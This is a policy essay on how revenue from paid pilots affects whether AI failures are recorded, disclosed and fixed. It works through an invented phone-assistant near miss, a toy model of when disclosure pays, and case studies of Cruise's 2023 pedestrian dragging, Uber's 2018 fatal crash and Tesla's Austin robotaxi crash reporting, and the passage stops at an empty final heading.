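# How revenue-generating pilots shape which AI failures get recorded and fixed

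## How a failure in a paid pilot gets recorded, escalated and fixed

In a paid pilot, a company charges customers for early, limited use of a system whose safety or reliability is still an open question. Robotaxi companies and sellers of medical software and business chatbots all run them. A failure is any case in which the system does not do what it should, even if nobody is harmed and nobody notices. The operator (the company that runs the system, whether or not it built it) is usually best placed to see a failure. It also tends to decide whether to record the failure, whom to tell and whether to pause the service, and it earns money from the service while it decides. That income may give the operator a reason to keep quiet, but paying customers also complain when a service goes wrong, and a company that wants to keep them has a reason to listen.

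### What makes a pilot a paid one

Under California rules that took effect in April 2018, members of the public could ride in a self-driving test car only if they paid no fee and the manufacturer received no compensation. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, planned its first robotaxi pilots around that rule in its proposed *Decision Authorizing a Pilot Test Program for Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2018). Waymo and others wanted to charge, but Commissioner Liane Randolph turned them down. She argued that free rides suited a pilot and would make riders more "mindful of their experiences" and readier to criticise, Leftlane News reported in *California allows driverless prototypes to carry passengers* (2018). Four years later the CPUC (2022) moved Cruise and Waymo from a testing programme without fares to "deployment" permits with fares,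 at first with a safety driver still in the car.

US rules on experimental medical devices fall somewhere in between. A sponsor may charge for a device under investigation, but only enough to recover its costs, and it may not "unduly prolong" the study, according to the regulation on FindLaw. Britain has chosen to let companies run pilots of self-driving passenger services as a business. In July 2025 the minister Heidi Alexander told Parliament to expect "commercial pilots of services with paying passengers and no safety driver" from spring 2026, in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*. The government opened applications on 22 May 2026 and expected passengers to be able to book rides later in the year, according to its *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026).

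The line between a pilot and a mature service is less clear. A service that still needs a safety driver, a limited operating area or a person checking each output is effectively a pilot, even if the regulator has given it a deployment permit.

### One failure and six filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path from a harm to an entry in a public database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. The invented case below shows how they work.

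Suppose a company sells landlords an AI phone assistant that takes repair calls from tenants. Forty buildings are in the pilot, and their landlords pay a monthly fee for each one. One night a tenant calls to say the kitchen smells of gas. The assistant treats this as a complaint about a smell and books a plumber for Thursday. The tenant opens the windows and calls the gas company, whose engineer finds a leaking valve. This is a near miss, a failure that could have caused harm but did not. The tenant pays the assistant's seller nothing and so is a third party, someone the system affects who is not its customer.

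A failure has to be detected before it can be recorded, and the operator only partly controls whether that happens. The operator's software registers the call as a success because it ended politely and produced a booking, but the tenant knows something went wrong. With young AI products, it is common for people to notice failures that software misses. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People such as engineers and customers, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative-AI services, against 13.7% in other cloud services. The paper attributes this partly to immaturity, since 45.9% of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview, and partly to engineers having adapted many of the monitors from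 other kinds of software. Users often caught the cases in which the model produced bad output, but the study does not separate customers' reports from engineers' in the 38.3%.

The operator has much more control over what the failure is attributed to. The landlord hears about the gas second-hand and may assume that the tenant mumbled or that the plumber's office mixed up the booking. Only the operator has the audio, the transcript and the version number of the model that took the call.

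The operator has the most control over recording. A support worker can log the call as a safety incident or a scheduling error, or just close the ticket, and the audio may be deleted after thirty days under a retention policy written without gas leaks in mind. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, Sean McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, argues that the firms that understand failures best have the most reason not to write them down, because plaintiffs' lawyers hope to obtain detailed written accounts of harm in court proceedings. Many of these firms instead collect "incident analogues", such as complaints and bug reports. The gas call may well survive in the operator's files, but under a name that no one searching for safety incidents would think to look for.

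Disclosure means the record reaches someone who reports it. The operator controls what it tells the landlord and the authorities, though it cannot stop the tenant from posting about the call. Researchers have counted disclosures in only one channel, filings to investors, and companies rarely report incidents there. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that the companies involved made to the US securities regulator before and after each one. The companies themselves had reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. These filings are a narrow test because a company has to include only what a reasonable investor would think important. Some of the companies may have told customers or a safety regulator but not investors.

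The operator has little control over capture, the step at which a database picks up the report. The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers, who mostly send in news articles. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors had sent 4,932. The OECD's incident monitor works from clusters of news stories. A failure that causes a smell of gas but no injury is unlikely to make the news, so both databases are likely to miss it.

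The last filter is the scope of the database that receives the report. The AI Incident Database accepts an alleged "near harm event". The OECD calls an event an incident only if it led to harm, and a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm. The same phone call is therefore an incident in the AI Incident Database but at most a hazard in the OECD's.

Losses compound from stage to stage. If each stage let through 60 of every 100 failures, a generous assumption for near misses, fewer than five of the original 100 would get through them all.

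### The three decisions

An operator has to decide what counts as an incident, what to escalate, and when to stop the testing or the service. These are the decisions to look for in real cases.

A failure counts as an incident when it meets a written definition that requires someone to log or report it. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the EU's AI Act and the new laws in California and New York define only narrower terms, such as "serious incident" or "critical safety incident", but not "incident" itself. The EU definition also leaves out near misses. US federal crash-reporting rules set thresholds for robotaxis, but for most products the operator writes its own definition for failures below the legal threshold.

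The operator also chooses how to count failures. An unchanged system can fail many people in nearly the same way, and it is hard to say whether that makes one incident or many, as Paeth, Atherton and colleagues describe in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. If the phone assistant mishandles eleven gas calls in a month, the operator could log one software defect or eleven incidents. Either is defensible, but only logging eleven incidents lets anyone calculate a failure rate.

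Escalation is passing a failure to someone with the power to act on it, such as a senior manager, a regulator or a reviewing doctor. Some escalation is automatic. In an example that Chen and colleagues reproduce, a Microsoft monitor raises a high-severity incident whenever the failure rate passes 4% over the previous 60 minutes. Such a rule suits outages, but it would never fire for a single gas call among a thousand ordinary ones. A person has to judge how bad the outcome of that call could have been. Industries with long experience of rare disasters collect near misses systematically for this reason. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI and no standard severity scale.

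Escalating a failure does not guarantee that anyone will remove its cause. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious generative-AI incidents in the Microsoft study, but code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes, because on-call engineers had little time and chose quicker remedies such as rolling back to an earlier version. An operator can truthfully call a failure "resolved" once service is restored, even if the cause remains.

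Revenue most directly affects the decision to stop. A stopping rule is a condition, set in advance, under which a service pauses or a phase of testing ends. For the phone assistant, the rule might be that all emergencies go back to human dispatchers after two missed gas calls in a month. California's 2018 pilots required 30 days of permitted operation on the road before a car could carry passengers, but a car could meet that requirement without showing any particular level of safety. An operator loses fees by pausing or by keeping paid human checkers for longer than competitors do. Under financial pressure, it therefore has reason both to continue after a failure and to end testing before one appears.

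### When reporting pays

A toy model makes the pull of revenue easier to see. It is purely illustrative. An operator that has found a failure gains from reporting it when

pL + V > C

where p is the chance that outsiders find the failure anyway, L is the extra loss the operator suffers if they do and it turns out to have hidden the matter, V is the value of what it learns by reporting, and C is the cost of reporting, including lost revenue. Silence costs pL on average. Reporting costs C and returns V.

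An earlier version of this idea appears in the economics of law enforcement, in Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1991). A person who has done something harmful can confess and pay a sanction r, or keep quiet and face a probability p of an examination that leads to a larger sanction s. He confesses if and only if r is no greater than ps. Except when the two sides are equal, this condition matches the inequality above without V, with r in place of C and s in place of L. Kaplow and Shavell advised governments to set r equal to ps so that wrongdoers turn themselves in, which saves the cost of examining them without weakening deterrence. They assumed that wrongdoers know what they did and that an examination always reveals the truth. The inequality above includes V because an operator with a half-tested AI system may not know how often it fails or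 why.

Now let the operator start charging. The figures below are invented.

| | Unpaid trial | Paid pilot, quiet customers | Paid pilot, vocal customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance that outsiders find it | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| L, extra loss if hidden and found | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| V, value of learning | $30,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| C, cost of reporting | $50,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
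| pL + V | $70,000 | $130,000 | $170,000 |
| Does reporting pay? | Yes | No | Yes |

Charging triples C, because a report may now lead to refunds, cancelled contracts or a paused service. It also raises V, because a fix now protects income, and p, because paying customers have a reason to complain. The threshold in the paid pilot is p = 0.25. The theory doesn't determine whether p in a real pilot will be above or below that threshold, so evidence is needed to establish the direction of the effect.

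Charging may not raise p. Randolph argued for free rides on the opposite assumption, that people who ride for nothing make better critics, and neither she nor the Microsoft researchers compared paying users with non-paying ones. Customers also complain about the problems they experience themselves, so the landlord will notice an invoice for an unnecessary plumber's visit but may not know about a gas leak that the tenant can smell.

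The model leaves out that an operator can often learn from a failure without telling anyone outside the company. If its engineers can fix the gas problem quietly, the company gains V whether or not it reports the failure, so pL is the only financial reason to report. For the pilot with vocal customers, pL is $120,000, less than the $150,000 cost of reporting, so reporting no longer pays. The company then fixes the fault without leaving a public record. It therefore makes sense to ask separately whether an operator repaired a failure and whether it disclosed it, because revenue could encourage repair while discouraging disclosure.

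C also has parts that are unrelated to sales. A company that gave its product away would still fear bad headlines and the lawsuits that McGregor describes, so hiding a failure in a paid pilot does not by itself show that a company did so for the revenue.

### What a clean record leaves unknown

Operators often justify ending a test by citing a run without failures. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gave surgeons who boasted of zero complications a simple formula for judging such runs. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

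This rule of three follows from the chance of seeing no failures. If each trial fails with probability q, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. The bound is the value of q at which that chance is 5%, so (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) ≈ −q, so q ≈ 3/n.

Suppose the phone company planned to have human dispatchers listen in until the assistant had handled 3,000 emergency calls. After 300 calls without a mistake, it sends the dispatchers home because they cost money and the record looks perfect. The failure rate could still be up to 1 in 100 after 300 clean calls, while 3,000 clean calls would have lowered that bound to 1 in 1,000. If the service then grows to 20,000 emergency calls a year, the company cannot rule out 200 mishandled calls a year, a figure the full test would have cut to 20. The true number may be far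 lower than either, but the dispatchers who might have found out are no longer listening.

The calculation depends on its denominator, the number of miles, patients or conversations over which failures are counted. The assistant may have taken 30,000 calls by then, and a press release could cite that total, but 29,700 of them were about dripping taps and are no evidence of how it handles gas calls. The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure. If the dispatchers catch only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Software trials are also seldom independent, as the formula requires, because the same fault recurs whenever the same kind of call comes in. An update produces a partly new system, so the count of calls without a failure has to start again.

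Interpreting crash counts also requires knowing how far the vehicles drove. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant US crash reports for automated vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose faster, from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles. Their mileage figures, however, come from an industry association and from milestones that Waymo chose to publicise. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, so the rate still depends on figures they choose to release.

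### What would show that revenue mattered

The strongest evidence is a document, such as an internal message or an investigator's account of a meeting, in which someone weighs money against reporting a failure, fixing it or stopping the pilot. This kind of document comes closest to showing motive, though one manager's email may not explain what the whole company did.

Timing and incentive are weaker evidence. A company that reports a crash late during a fundraising round had a reason to delay, but it may also have needed time to work out what happened, its lawyers may have insisted on waiting, or the rule may not have covered the crash. The dates alone don't show which of these explains the late report.

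A third kind of evidence is correlation across many products or companies. Allmendinger and colleagues found that company filings had covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. The gap persisted when they compared different harms within the same companies. This fits the view that firms disclose what could cost them money, but the researchers could not see what the incidents cost, so the link to money is an inference. The pattern also concerns risk warnings to investors rather than decisions inside a pilot.

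All of this evidence comes from failures that somebody found out about, which are not a representative sample. According to Mengesha and colleagues, an event is most likely to enter a database if it is sudden, dramatic and clearly caused by AI, and if the victim is articulate and speaks English. It also helps if a regulator is involved. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian meets most of these conditions, while a clinical alert that never sounds meets hardly any. The sample also leaves out failures that companies successfully concealed and failures that they fixed soon after a customer complained, without any journalist hearing of them. It can therefore miss cases where revenue discouraged disclosure as well as cases where it sped up a fix. Known cases can show how revenue enters a decision, but not how often it does.

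## Cruise's driverless taxis in San Francisco and the crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' (GM) robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another driver had just knocked into its path. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging, but the company did not mention it when it briefed its main regulators that day. The public knows a good deal about what happened inside Cruise because the company released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which includes internal messages and an engineering analysis (Cruise, 2024).

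### A paid service with little income from fares

Cruise began charging for driverless rides in June 2022, when CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) allowed fares on selected streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. On 10 August 2023, the commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise charge anywhere in San Francisco at any hour, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). The vote mainly added the right to earn money, because Cruise could already offer free driverless rides throughout the city, day and night (CPUC, 2023).

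San Francisco's transport agencies had asked the commission to wait. They had collected 92 cases from the last seven months of 2022 in which people called 911 about a self-driving car that had stopped where it shouldn't. Most of the cars were Cruise's, and companies did not have to report such stops to the commission. The agencies also calculated that Cruise had a higher rate of injury crashes than human drivers. In CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), the commissioners called the city's examples "anecdotes" and found its calculation too weak to use because it was based on four collisions in about 790,000 miles, three of which happened with a safety driver on board. They agreed that near misses could be early warnings of serious accidents, but they set no limit on Cruise's fleet size and no minimum level of performance.

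In its resolution, the commission counted five collisions under Cruise's driverless fare permit, none of which had injured anyone. An appendix to the resolution describes a June 2022 crash involving a driverless Cruise car, after which people from both vehicles received treatment for minor injuries. The commission may have left that crash out of its count because the car was running under a different permit.

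A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the car's passenger was hurt. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether self-driving cars may use the roads, told the company to halve its active fleet, according to Hull (2023), in *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half*.

Cruise had promised investors rapid growth. In July 2023, when it had about 300 robotaxis in San Francisco, its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, told investors that a city could absorb at least several thousand, Mission Local reported. The company was aiming for $1 billion of revenue in 2025, and GM's chief executive spoke of $50 billion by 2030, according to Reuters. Insurance Journal's *Robotaxi Coming to Austin and Phoenix* (2022) reported Vogt as saying that new services in those cities would be "revenue-generating" from the start. By April 2023 he was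 describing the technology as proven and the task as "reaching scale and driving that top-line revenue", according to Creative Collaboration's *Why GM-backed Cruise’s robotaxi quest might actually work out* (2023).

Cruise earned very little from fares. It lost $561 million in the first quarter of 2023 and brought in $30 million, mostly from interest and other sources unrelated to its operations, techyes reported. It was making about 1,000 driverless trips a day with passengers. At $20 a trip, fares would have come to $20,000 a day, against losses of more than $6 million a day. Cruise therefore had little reason to hide a crash to protect its fare income, which was worth far less than permission to expand.

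### What the car did

Exponent, an engineering firm, reconstructed the crash for Cruise from the car's data and video. The pedestrian was crossing against the signal and had paused in the lane next to the Cruise car's when a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car, which began sending braking and steering commands about a quarter of a second before it hit her. That was only enough time to slow from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid her and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have either.

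The car's software then responded incorrectly. It chose a response based on where the impact had occurred, which it inferred from the last position recorded for the object the car hit. Just before the collision, the laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software registered a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, whereas after a side collision the car was supposed to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map kept the software from registering this.

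The car paused for less than a tenth of a second and set off again with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. It never identified her as a person under the car. It stopped because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

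The car had no passenger, so there was no paying customer who saw the failure and could have helped bring it to light. The woman the car injured was a third party.

### How the news spread inside Cruise

A contractor at the scene photographed blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the car finally stopped. Cruise told him to bring in his phone instead of posting the pictures in the usual Slack channel, and he thought this was to protect the woman's privacy. Staff put the pictures in the incident database by 2:23 a.m. A 45-second video showing the whole event had been ready since 2:14, but Cruise's system didn't notify anyone until it had processed all the car's data, at 6:28.

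In the meantime, managers had a 14-second clip that ended before the dragging. Early news stories blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan. Executives spent much of the night trying to correct the stories, and one wrote that the company was "under siege".

At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, told a Slack channel of 77 people that the car had driven on for another one or two lengths after stopping. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian had been underneath, and Wood replied that he believed so. More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6 a.m. where the movement was discussed. During the meeting, the chief operating officer, Gil West, passed the news to Vogt and five other senior leaders. Vogt responded by proposing to simulate what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place, which he thought "might be quite powerful", according to notes on the investigation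 by Luu, a software engineer who transcribed many of the messages.

Escalation inside the company had therefore worked. Within three hours of Wood's message, the people who could stop the service knew what the car had done.

At a meeting of senior leaders at 12:40 p.m. that day, safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until a quick software fix was ready. Vogt and West decided that the data did not justify it, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. They also closed the crisis team's "war room" the same day, and a plan for a smaller group to keep meeting was not carried out.

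### What regulators and reporters learned

Cruise briefed several authorities on 3 October, including the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Its staff planned to give a short overview, play the full video and wait for questions. The table is based on Quinn Emanuel's account.

| Audience | What Cruise showed or said | What happened about the dragging |
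|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, morning | Full video, with connection problems | No one discussed it |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | Full video, which kept freezing or going blank | Cruise did not mention it, but sent the video at 1:40 p.m. |
| DMV and highway patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Full video, according to most of the Cruise staff; footage that ended at the first stop, according to the DMV | Cruise did not mention it, and uploaded the video on 13 October |
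| CPUC, about 12:30 p.m. | A phone call; the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered the video | Cruise did not mention it, and supplied the video on 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | Full video, several times, with no connection problems | Officials noticed and asked, and Cruise confirmed it |
| Reporters, into the afternoon | A 21-second clip that ended at the impact | Cruise told them the car had stopped immediately |

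Wood showed city officials the same video in the same way as he had that morning, but this time the connection worked, and the officials saw at once that the car had moved with a woman underneath. What a regulator learned about the crash depended largely on the quality of Wood's home internet connection.

Cruise's staff knew that the car's movement mattered. While preparing for the NHTSA meeting, the deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, called it the "biggest issue candidly". At the meeting, someone said that a car should never move while a person is trapped beneath it. Those present disagree about who said it first. Wood was probably talking about the rescue, but nobody from Cruise pointed out that the car had done so. After the DMV meeting, Fenrick wrote that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved", according to Luu's transcript. Nobody called the regulators back to make sure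 they understood. The DMV eventually learned of the dragging from another government agency.

Cruise treated reporters worse. At 6:45 a.m. its leaders discussed correcting the company's public statement and decided that changing it would damage their credibility. Staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately" after the impact, although senior members of the communications team now knew that this was false. Several outlets published the claim. Forbes asked about the dragging on 5 October and got no answer. Its article the next day appears to have been the first public report of the dragging.

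### What the written reports left out

A federal order required Cruise to file a report within a day describing what happened before, during and after the crash. The company gave the job to a paralegal who did not know that its car had dragged the woman. Two lawyers and the communications director received his draft. Cruise made small changes, such as replacing "launching" with "deflecting" in the account of how the Nissan threw the woman, but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

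Before filing the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for any news, particularly about the pedestrian's condition. One answered "Unfortunately no", meaning he had heard nothing about her health. The paralegal took this to mean there was no news at all and reported no updates. The dragging first appeared in the 30-day report, in early November, after GM had urged Cruise's chief legal officer to take a closer look. By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's permit.

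Cruise also filed one fewer report on the crash because of its commercial status. California has a form for collisions involving self-driving cars that asks for a written account of the accident. Cruise understood the form to apply only to cars running under a testing permit, and this car was running under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge for driverless rides. On Cruise's reading, moving from testing to paid service had removed a duty to describe the crash to the DMV. The gap resulted from the rules, regardless of Cruise's motives.

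### Whether Cruise meant to deceive

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It also found that leaders were so focused on correcting news coverage of the Nissan's role that they neglected other matters. It concluded that the evidence "does not establish" that anyone set out to mislead regulators.

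The best support for that conclusion is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and played it repeatedly to city officials. A company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would have been foolish to show it to other agencies on the same day. But there is some evidence against the conclusion, because interviewees recalled hearing that a colleague had been relieved the DMV did not notice, and one remembered the phrase "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel reasoned that relief after a meeting does not prove there was a plan beforehand.

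Cruise and GM were both Quinn Emanuel's clients. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's, and described almost nothing of what passed between the two companies. GM's role matters because Quinn Emanuel credits GM with getting the dragging into the 30-day report. The firm did not interview the regulators, and some laid-off Cruise staff declined to talk or did not respond. Smith thought the evidence was already clear that Cruise had misled the public, at some point intentionally.

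Prosecutors later went further than Quinn Emanuel. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the agency's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. A company may accept such wording to settle a case, and the admission doesn't identify which employee had the intent. Even so, Quinn Emanuel's finding no longer settles whether Cruise tried to deceive NHTSA. Neither document gives revenue as the motive.

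Luu argued that conduct the investigators condemned would be normal at a technology company, and was probably more open than that of most large ones. On that view, Cruise brought the tech industry's ordinary habits into a field where regulators expect companies to volunteer bad news.

### The suspension, the fix and the end of the business

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing the car's behaviour after the collision and Cruise's failure to disclose that behaviour on 3 October. Under the CPUC's rules, losing the DMV permit automatically ended the paid service. Cruise announced a pause in its driverless operations elsewhere a few days later.

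On 2 November Cruise filed a recall covering 950 of its driving systems. Its engineers had written a software update that would have kept the car still after the collision, and the company promised to install it before resuming driverless service. Cruise's driverless cars had kept running for three weeks after its staff raised the question of grounding them.

The fines came later and were small:

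- The CPUC settled its claim that Cruise had withheld information for $112,500 in 2024, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Cruise had first offered $75,000.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 for leaving out details of the crash, an amount KSFO also reported.
- Cruise agreed in November 2024 to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, Claims Journal (2024) reported. Such an agreement lets a company avoid trial if it keeps to the terms.

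The penalties total about $2.1 million. Cruise lost $732 million in the third quarter of 2023, according to Zacks, so the penalties equalled a little over six hours of losses. The suspension did Cruise far more harm. It stopped the San Francisco service and delayed Cruise's revenue targets while the losses continued, as Fortune (2023) noted. Vogt resigned in November, and in December the company cut 24% of its staff.

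GM gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. KQED reported that Cruise had lost more than $10 billion on its operations and brought in less than $500 million since GM bought control in 2016. The crash led GM to cut its spending on Cruise, but Cruise had been losing huge sums long before then.

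### Uber's fatal test crash in 2018

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a safety driver, whose job was to take over if the system failed, but no passenger, so the trip earned no fare. Uber had carried members of the public in other self-driving cars in Tempe, so the wider programme was not purely experimental.

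The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents, published its findings in 2019. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The board named that distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor assessment of risk and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Uber could check whether its drivers were paying attention but rarely did. The board found that Uber had made the weak supervision worse by cutting the number of people in each car from two to one.

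A company can take serious risks with public safety even when it has no fares to protect, and deadlines may have been enough to make Uber do so. The New York Times reported soon after Uber's crash that the company's team was under pressure to offer a driverless service by the end of the year. Cruise had made similar promises, and both companies needed to convince the people funding them that a large business was close.

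The comparison is less helpful on disclosure, because Uber's main failings were in how it ran its tests before the crash, while Cruise's were mostly in what it told people afterwards. Uber stopped all its road tests within a day, whereas Cruise kept its driverless cars running until the DMV intervened. That difference could reflect Cruise's commercial stake, but it could just as well be because Uber's car had killed someone, while a human driver had started the chain of events in San Francisco.

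### How far revenue explains what Cruise did

Everyone involved could see that bad news about the crash might slow Cruise's growth. On the morning of 3 October, the head of the DMV was already due at Cruise's offices to discuss expanding the San Francisco fleet, and the briefing on the crash took place during that visit. Two weeks later, a DMV official hinted that the department wanted to finish with the crash before it considered Cruise's "ramp up plan". Cruise learned that its permit was in danger when an executive tried to find out why the DMV had gone quiet about the expansion.

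That is evidence of timing and incentive, but no published message shows anyone at Cruise weighing revenue or expansion against telling a regulator about the dragging. The messages are full of anger at the press and fear of blame. Those feelings may have had a commercial source, since Cruise needed public support to expand, but a company with nothing to sell could also resent headlines that left out the driver who caused the collision. If anyone discussed the financial stakes openly, it may well have been in conversations between Cruise and GM, which are largely missing from the record.

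Cruise's silence was also a bad way to protect its business. By the afternoon of 3 October, NHTSA had a copy of the video and three city agencies had watched it, so the DMV was very likely to find out. In the earlier model, p was close to 1 and L was the permit on which every growth target in California depended. A company calculating its commercial interest would have called the DMV that day. Cruise didn't, which makes panic and poor coordination a more convincing explanation than a deliberate choice to put revenue ahead of honesty.

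Revenue is more likely to have influenced the decision to keep the cars running. Grounding the fleet would have halted the paid service and visibly weakened Cruise's claims of growth. Vogt and West rejected that option within minutes of seeing a chart of how the car had dragged someone. They cited the cars' safety record, and nothing published shows that they had another reason. Commercial pressure probably made that argument easier to accept, but the record cannot show that they would have decided differently without it.

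## Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin and the federal crash-reporting rules

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA omitted the fact that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. It reported its crashes to NHTSA, but for almost a year it withheld the descriptions of all of them from the public. Both companies reported under the same federal order, which NHTSA relaxed in the month Tesla launched its service.

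### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies only to companies that NHTSA names in it, which numbered 106 in May 2026. The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least under some conditions, and a prototype counts as one even with a safety operator on board. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as the Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software in Tesla owners' cars, steers and controls speed while a person stays fully attentive.

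An event counts as a crash only if it involves a physical impact with another road user or property and causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The system must also have been engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before the impact or during the crash. A company's reporting deadline runs from the day it receives notice, even if it hasn't checked the facts. Notice can come from its own sensors, a news story or a customer's complaint.

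The deadline depends on how serious the crash was:

- A company has five days to report a death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated vehicles, a crash that ends with a tow truck also counts.
- It has until the 15th of the next month to report a lesser crash involving an automated vehicle, if it expects the damage to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, it reports only if its vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.
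- If it learns something materially new about a crash it reported on the five-day track, such as an injury, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month.

Breaking these rules can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a ceiling of about $139 million for a related series.

The earlier version was stricter. Companies had one day to report crashes that hurt someone or involved a vulnerable road user, and they had to update those reports within ten days. They also had to report every automated-vehicle crash, however slight, according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026). Cruise filed its incomplete one-day and ten-day reports under that timetable.

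NHTSA applies these federal duties "regardless of whether commercial fares are collected" (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026), so the federal rules do not have the gap that Cruise saw in California's.

### Three events and the records they leave

The three invented events below all involve a robotaxi driving itself.

| Event | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A van scrapes a robotaxi waiting at a red light and does $600 of damage | Monthly report | No report |
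| A car runs into the back of a robotaxi, and an ambulance takes the passenger to hospital | Report within one day | Report within five days |
| A robotaxi turns across a cyclist, who swerves and stays upright | No report | No report |

If the robotaxi had scraped the van, the company would still have to report the $600 of damage. NHTSA designed the threshold to filter out cases where another vehicle hits a stationary robotaxi, because it had found that minor "fender benders" seldom helped its investigations. It accepts that a stationary car can contribute to a collision, for instance by stopping somewhere unexpected, but it now receives reports of such collisions only when they are more serious. The company also estimates the damage itself, and an estimate of $900 instead of $1,100 can mean that no federal record exists.

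The cyclist came closest to being killed, but no version of the order has required reports of near misses. It also didn't require Waymo to report that its robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses, because they hit no one. NHTSA can investigate such incidents if it hears about them from someone else. In September 2026 a member of the public sent it three links to videos that allegedly showed Tesla robotaxis speeding in active school zones. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the agency opened a review on 9 October, with no crashes on file.

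### A small service with an employee in the car

Tesla started in Austin with about a dozen cars, each carrying a human safety monitor, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The cars had covered about 700,000 paid miles by the end of November 2025. Tesla slowly began removing monitors on 22 January 2026. In March, the electric-car news site Electrek (2026) put the Austin fleet at about 35 cars, using data from people who had reverse-engineered Tesla's app. All but one still had a monitor with a finger on a kill switch. When Electrek checked the app in February, cars were available less than 20% of the time.

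Fares from a few dozen cars in Austin can't have meant much to a company of Tesla's size. As with Cruise, the larger revenue would come from expansion, and Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's executives wanted to add seven operating areas in 2026. A crash record that looked bad, or that competitors could learn from, threatened those plans more than it threatened current fares.

### The missing narratives

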